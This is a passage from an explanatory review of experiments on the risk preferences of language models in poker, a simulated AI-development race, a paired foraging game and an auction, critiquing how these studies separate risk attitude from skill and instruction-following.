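A researcher can't call a player risk seeking without knowing how many hands a risk-neutral player would enter. A risk-neutral player enters every hand that gains chips on average compared with folding, and folds the rest. The number of such hands depends on the player's position at the table, the stack sizes and the opponents, and Rong and colleagues do not calculate it. A model that enters too many hands may be giving up expected chips for the chance of a big pot, or it may fail to identify which hands lose chips on average.

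Raising is also an unreliable sign of risk-taking, because it can end the hand immediately. In one sample hand, Claude raised to 35 chips with a king and a jack, and won the pot when everyone else folded. If it had only called, it would probably have had to keep playing against several opponents.

The response to higher blinds has a strategic explanation too. Multiplying both the blinds and the stacks by 20 would change only the units, so the ratio between them is what matters. Here, stacks fell from 100 big blinds to 5. Some weak hands are worth playing only because they occasionally win a very large pot, which isn't possible with shallow stacks. A risk-neutral player would therefore stop playing those hands, and would look more cautious on both of the study's measures if she didn't replace them with others.

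The results at the table do not settle the matter either. When six copies of one model play each other, each seat wins about one hand in six, whatever the style of play. Gemini therefore won 81% of the hands it entered largely because it entered so few. GPT-5.4 won the most hands at mixed tables, but Rong and colleagues report chips only for the hands a model won, so GPT-5.4's losses in other hands could have cancelled its gains.

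Other poker experiments suggest that the differences in style are real, although the rates depend on the set-up. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) ran 50 short tournaments among seven models, with rising blinds and notes that the models could carry from hand to hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro again entered the fewest hands (14.8%) and GPT-5.4 the most (32.0%). If the order had been random, those two models would have had a 1 in 42 chance of taking those two places. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), which used other models and deeper stacks, the share of hands entered ranged only from 9.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 23.7% for GPT-5 mini. That highest rate would have been fairly low in *Poker Arena*.

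The two models at the extremes of how often they entered hands, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, both lost chips in Singla and colleagues' 50 tournaments. GPT-5.4 lost 1,060 and Gemini lost 2,095, a difference well within chance. Claude Opus 4.6, which entered 28.6% of hands, won 15,730. Gemini's results also varied less from one tournament to the next than Claude's. Risk aversion would produce a lower average with less variation, but so would a habit of folding hands that a better player would play.

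Two poker studies provide direct evidence that skill is part of the explanation. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) compared GPT-5.3 with a specialised program that plays close to the theoretical optimum, and found that GPT-5.3 raised and folded at the wrong frequencies. The model also mistook the suits of its cards about 2% of the time. Language models did not seem to consider the range of cards they and their opponents might hold. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), older models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini lost to an algorithm designed to find unexploitable play, though the larger ones could beat weaker programs.

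These studies support the claim that models have recognisable poker styles, but not that the styles are risk preferences. A small change to the game could separate style from risk preference. In another of Rong and colleagues' sample hands, GPT-5.4 needed to put in 220 chips to call, with 515 already in the pot. If no further betting could follow, calling would gain chips on average whenever the chance of winning exceeded 220/(515 + 220), or about 30%. An experimenter could end the betting there, turn all the cards face up and vary the number of chips needed to call. The lowest chance of winning at which the model still calls would then measure its risk preference, because the model would no longer have to guess anything about its opponents.

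### A race between two companies

A simpler game makes the trade-off between speed and danger explicit. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed it for pairs of people, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave it to language models. Each player runs a company that is developing AI. In every round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. The round also pays each company a small amount:

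| Own choice | Other company plays Safe | Other company plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it ends after each round with a probability of 20%, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. A winner, including one that shares the prize, then faces a possible setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Its probability is

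q = p × (number of Unsafe rounds / number of all rounds)

where the maximum risk p is 10%, 60% or 90% and stays fixed during a race. The loser keeps its small payments and never faces the setback.

Suppose a race with p = 60% lasts ten rounds and the other company always plays Safe. A company that plays Unsafe in four rounds advances 6 × 1 + 4 × 1.5 = 12, against 10 for its rival. It earns 6 × 1.0 + 4 × 2.4 = 15.6 from the rounds, or 115.6 with the prize. Its setback probability is 0.6 × 4/10 = 24%, so its expected payoff is 0.76 × 115.6, or about 88. The same calculation for other numbers of Unsafe rounds gives this table.

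| Unsafe rounds, of 10 | Progress | Setback probability | Payoff without a setback | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (tie) | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 6% | 111.4 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 24% | 115.6 | 87.9 |
| 10 | 15 | 60% | 124 | 49.6 |

Against a rival who stays Safe, one Unsafe round is best because it wins the whole prize at little risk. Under CRRA, anyone with an r below about 0.9 would prefer it to the certain 60, and Holt and Laury classify an r of 0.9 as very risk averse. So playing Unsafe once or twice doesn't show a taste for risk. How often a player chooses Unsafe depends at least as much on whether she expects her rival to stay Safe as on her attitude to risk.

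Fernández Domingos and Han found that human players in the race chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind than when they were ahead.

### Whether the models follow the game

A model can return a valid move without tracking its position in the race. To check for this, Pham and colleagues asked a model 41 kinds of question about the rules, payoffs and state of play, and scored 685 answers.

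| What the question required | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state from past moves | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model got the rules right but could not keep track of the race. Including a correct calculator result in the questions raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%, so arithmetic accounted for only part of the difficulty.

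Pham and colleagues also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through several different stories. Some stories changed how often the model played Unsafe when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Which letter stood for which action should not matter to a player who understood the game. In a comprehension test for this version, the model updated the state correctly only 12.5% of the time.

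However, the model that failed these tests was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. Pham and colleagues' main comparison with people used seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and they did not report the same audit for any of them. Readers can only infer whether those models can follow the race from how they play it. The next table shows how often five of these models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk when each raced a copy of itself.

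| Model | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |

The three Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger rose. The two GPT models barely responded to a ninefold increase in risk, so GPT-5 nano may have rarely played Unsafe because of the action's name rather than because it judged the danger too high. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, playing Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. In a ten-round race, two companies that always play Unsafe each have an expected payoff of 63 at p = 10% and only 7 at p = 90%, while two that always play Safe each get 60. A player who could do this calculation, and expected its rival to do the same, might well make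 the same choices as Opus 5.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4 nano 54%, but they behaved differently despite the similar averages. Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences of moves by similarity and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's sequences fell into three patterns and all of Opus 5's into two. This difference is partly to be expected, because the human sample consisted of 340 different people and each model's sample consisted of one model playing itself. Copies of a single model are therefore a poor substitute for a group of human competitors.

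### A measured preference and an assigned one

Before the race, the human players chose among real-money gambles that ranged from cautious to bold. Pham and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.015) between these choices and how often the 341 players later chose Unsafe. Average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% from the most cautious group to the boldest. Lottery choices often fail to predict human behaviour elsewhere, and in this game the opponent's moves gave players a strong reason to set their own inclinations aside. However, the gamble choices differed between people with different patterns of play, so they may be related to how a person races, though not to how much risk the person takes in total.

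Pham and colleagues gave models their risk preference in the prompt. They adapted six persona descriptions from the same gamble scale and repeated the description at every move. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5 nano, 61.3 in Claude Sonnet 5, 81.6 in Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 in GPT-5.6 Terra.

The human and model figures measure different things, so they do not show that risk preference matters in models and not in people. The human figure measures whether differences that existed before the experiment also appeared in the game, whereas the model figure measures the effect of a difference the experimenter created. GPT-5.6 Terra almost never played Unsafe under one description and almost always did under another, so neither result shows what it prefers when the prompt contains no description. The persona works as an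 instruction about how to play. To compare people with models fairly, an experimenter could tell people to play as a daredevil, which would probably change their behaviour a great deal too, or give many models the gamble task without a persona and check whether those that took more risks also played Unsafe more often.

The persona instruction was also easy to follow in the race, because one action is called Unsafe and a model told to like risk could pick it by matching the words. The card task, where Han and colleagues' personas had little effect, has no such label. Repeating the persona experiment with the actions named P and Q would show how much of the effect depends on the label.

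The size of the effect shows how closely a model follows an instruction about risk, and this also differed between models. Terra was the most cautious of seven models under the most cautious persona, but came within 1.3 points of the boldest model under the boldest persona. A model's boldness ranking under one persona therefore doesn't predict its ranking under another. A developer who puts a sentence about risk into an agent's system prompt would need to test it with the model the agent uses.

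### Foraging with a partner

Players compete in poker and the race, whereas *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs who had to make a joint decision. A player chooses one of nine locations in a line, with a predator at the far end. Location x is worth x² points, so the reward rises from 1 to 81, but a player loses 10 points if attacked, and attacks are more likely closer to the predator. The player has to learn the probabilities of attack from the results. There are two predators, one more dangerous than the other.

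Okada and colleagues compared 764 people with agents in a foraging game. The agents all ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024. Each player first forages alone for 120 rounds, then plays 60 rounds with a partner. In the paired rounds, both partners choose a location privately, end up at the midpoint between their choices, and share the result.

To describe risk preference, they fitted a value for each location:

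Q(x) = V(x)·(x²)^θ − (1 − V(x))·10^θ

V(x) is the player's current estimate of the chance of not being attacked at location x. The exponent θ is 1 for a risk-neutral player, below 1 for a risk-averse one and above 1 for a risk-seeking one. For gains, θ equals 1 − r in the CRRA formula. At θ = 1, the reward at location 9 counts 8.1 times as much as the loss from an attack. At θ = 0.33 it counts twice as much, so a player with a low θ has less reason to go forward.

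Without a persona, the agents were slightly more cautious than people (an average θ of 0.65, against 0.74) and varied about half as much. Okada and colleagues wanted partners who disagreed, so they tried eight personas, kept three, and named each for the behaviour it produced.

| Persona | What the text asked for | θ | Average location alone | Points per round alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | The highest average payoff, with gains and losses weighed evenly | 0.33 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
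| Neutral | Risk and safety weighed about equally | 0.70 | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| Risky | The bolder option when a choice involves risk | 1.40 | 7.2 | 14.7 |

The text of the "averse" persona describes a risk-neutral player. Agents with this persona aimed for the highest average payoff but earned about half as much as the risky ones. They probably misjudged the danger, because a player who stays near the start rarely finds out what happens further forward. The fitted θ cannot reveal this misjudgment, because the calculation assumes that every player begins with the same estimate of the risk. An agent that began with a more pessimistic estimate would get a lower θ even if it were indifferent to risk. The two personas that did ask for caution were useless for the experiment because their agents never left location 1.

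In pairs, both people and agents moved towards their partner's usual location, but not in the same way.

| | People | Agents with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious partner's move towards the other, in locations | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Bold partner's move towards the other, in locations | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Correction in the next round per location of distance | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Average weight on the partner's preference (0 = none) | 0.34 | 0.21 |
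| Gain per round from having a partner, in points | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Among people, the bolder partner conceded more, whereas among agents the more cautious partner did. People also tended to move towards a partner who had just moved towards them, while the agents showed no clear sign of responding to their partner's last move.

Okada and colleagues call the agents' movement compromise, although they note that agents compromised more when it increased their rewards. Learning could explain much of the movement. A cautious agent with a bold partner ends up further forward than it would have gone alone, and finds that the rewards there are worth the attacks. If its persona is to seek the highest average payoff, it should then move forward whatever its partner wants. Showing the same results to an agent that forages alone would separate the two explanations. If that agent moved forward just as far,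 learning from the outcomes would be enough to explain the movement.

After each round, the players also divided the credit or blame. People who put more weight on their partner's preference were less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame. In the agents, this link was weak and disappeared once Okada and colleagues accounted for the distance between the partners. The agents chose an equal split 74% of the time, which left little variation to predict.

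### Less variety than among people

An auction experiment shows the same lack of variety in a task where models earned as much as people did. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now superseded, act as sellers for 60 rounds. The seller sets a reserve price from 0 to 100, below which the item stays unsold, so a high price risks losing the sale. People's prices averaged 27 with a standard deviation of 23, while the models' averages ranged from 16 to 23 and their standard deviations from 8 to 12, even though each model played 40 sellers with different demographic profiles. Instructions to seek risk raised the models' prices, while instructions to avoid it changed little, so Feng and colleagues infer that the models were already cautious. Caution doesn't explain every result, because with a single bidder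 a sale brings in exactly the reserve price, yet GPT-4o set it at about 2 on average, which suggests that it had not understood the rule. Showing the models 30 rounds of a real person's prices brought their own prices closer to that person's, but still with less variation. The bidders were simulated and did not react to the seller, so the task is closer to a lottery than to a game with opponents. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen comparisons between models and people in strategic settings, includes a similar result from an experimental market.

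### What games add, and what they leave out

In a game, a player's earlier moves help create the situation it faces next, which makes the behaviour more realistic and harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies. Under the bolder personas, GPT-5 nano played Unsafe more often when it was leading than when it was last. Unsafe moves put a company in the lead, so the leaders were mostly those that had already been playing Unsafe, and the result doesn't show that leading made the model more reckless. Experimenters would have to start models in randomly chosen positions to find out whether being ahead changes their behaviour.

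Losses accumulate in only some of these games. In Singla and colleagues' tournaments, chips carried over from hand to hand and a player could go broke. In the sample hands that Rong and colleagues print, players still start with full stacks hundreds of hands into a run, so the models never had to play on with a stack reduced by a bad loss. In the race, each Unsafe round adds to a risk that the company faces only at the end. This resembles an agent that skips one check after another and has no trouble until something fails.

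In games with other players, a choice also depends on what the player expects the others to do. Someone who plays Safe may dislike risk, want to avoid provoking her rival, or not have thought past the current round. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, offer a way to separate such causes. They estimate both what a model values and how well it pursues those values, including how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it discounts later results and how readily it repeats its last move. The values cover a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, but not attitude to risk, although one of the three games is a "collective-risk dilemma". Preferences estimated from standard tests did not consistently predict play in the three games, but estimates fitted to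 a model's play in one game helped predict its play in another. If extended to risk preference, the method could show whether a model that plays boldly in several games does so because of its preferences or because of the same planning errors.

So far, the ranking of models from boldest to most cautious has changed between tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* found that a GPT model was the boldest of the five that kept their order and a Claude model the most cautious. In Rong and colleagues' poker games, the GPT model was again the boldest, but a Gemini model was the most cautious and Claude was in the middle. In the AI race game, Gemini models took the most risks and GPT-5 nano the fewest. The versions and sizes differed, so these results don't prove that any single model is inconsistent, but they do show that you can't tell how much risk a model will take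 from the company that made it.

All these games are also much more structured than an agent's work. A player chooses from a few permitted actions (fold, call or raise; Safe or Unsafe; a number from 1 to 9), and a program keeps track of the state. The prompt gives the rules and usually makes the danger clear. An agent with access to a company's servers can issue almost any command, has to find out the system's state for itself, and may not realise that a command is dangerous.

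An agent doing real work can also reduce risk in ways that none of the games allows. Before changing a database, it can inspect the database, try the change on a copy, make a backup or ask the owner. A player in the race can only go slower. If an agent's safety depends mainly on whether it takes precautions like inspections and backups, a game that leaves them out cannot measure the behaviour that matters most. Designers could easily add one, for example by letting a company in the race spend a round on an inspection that lowers its chance of a setback.
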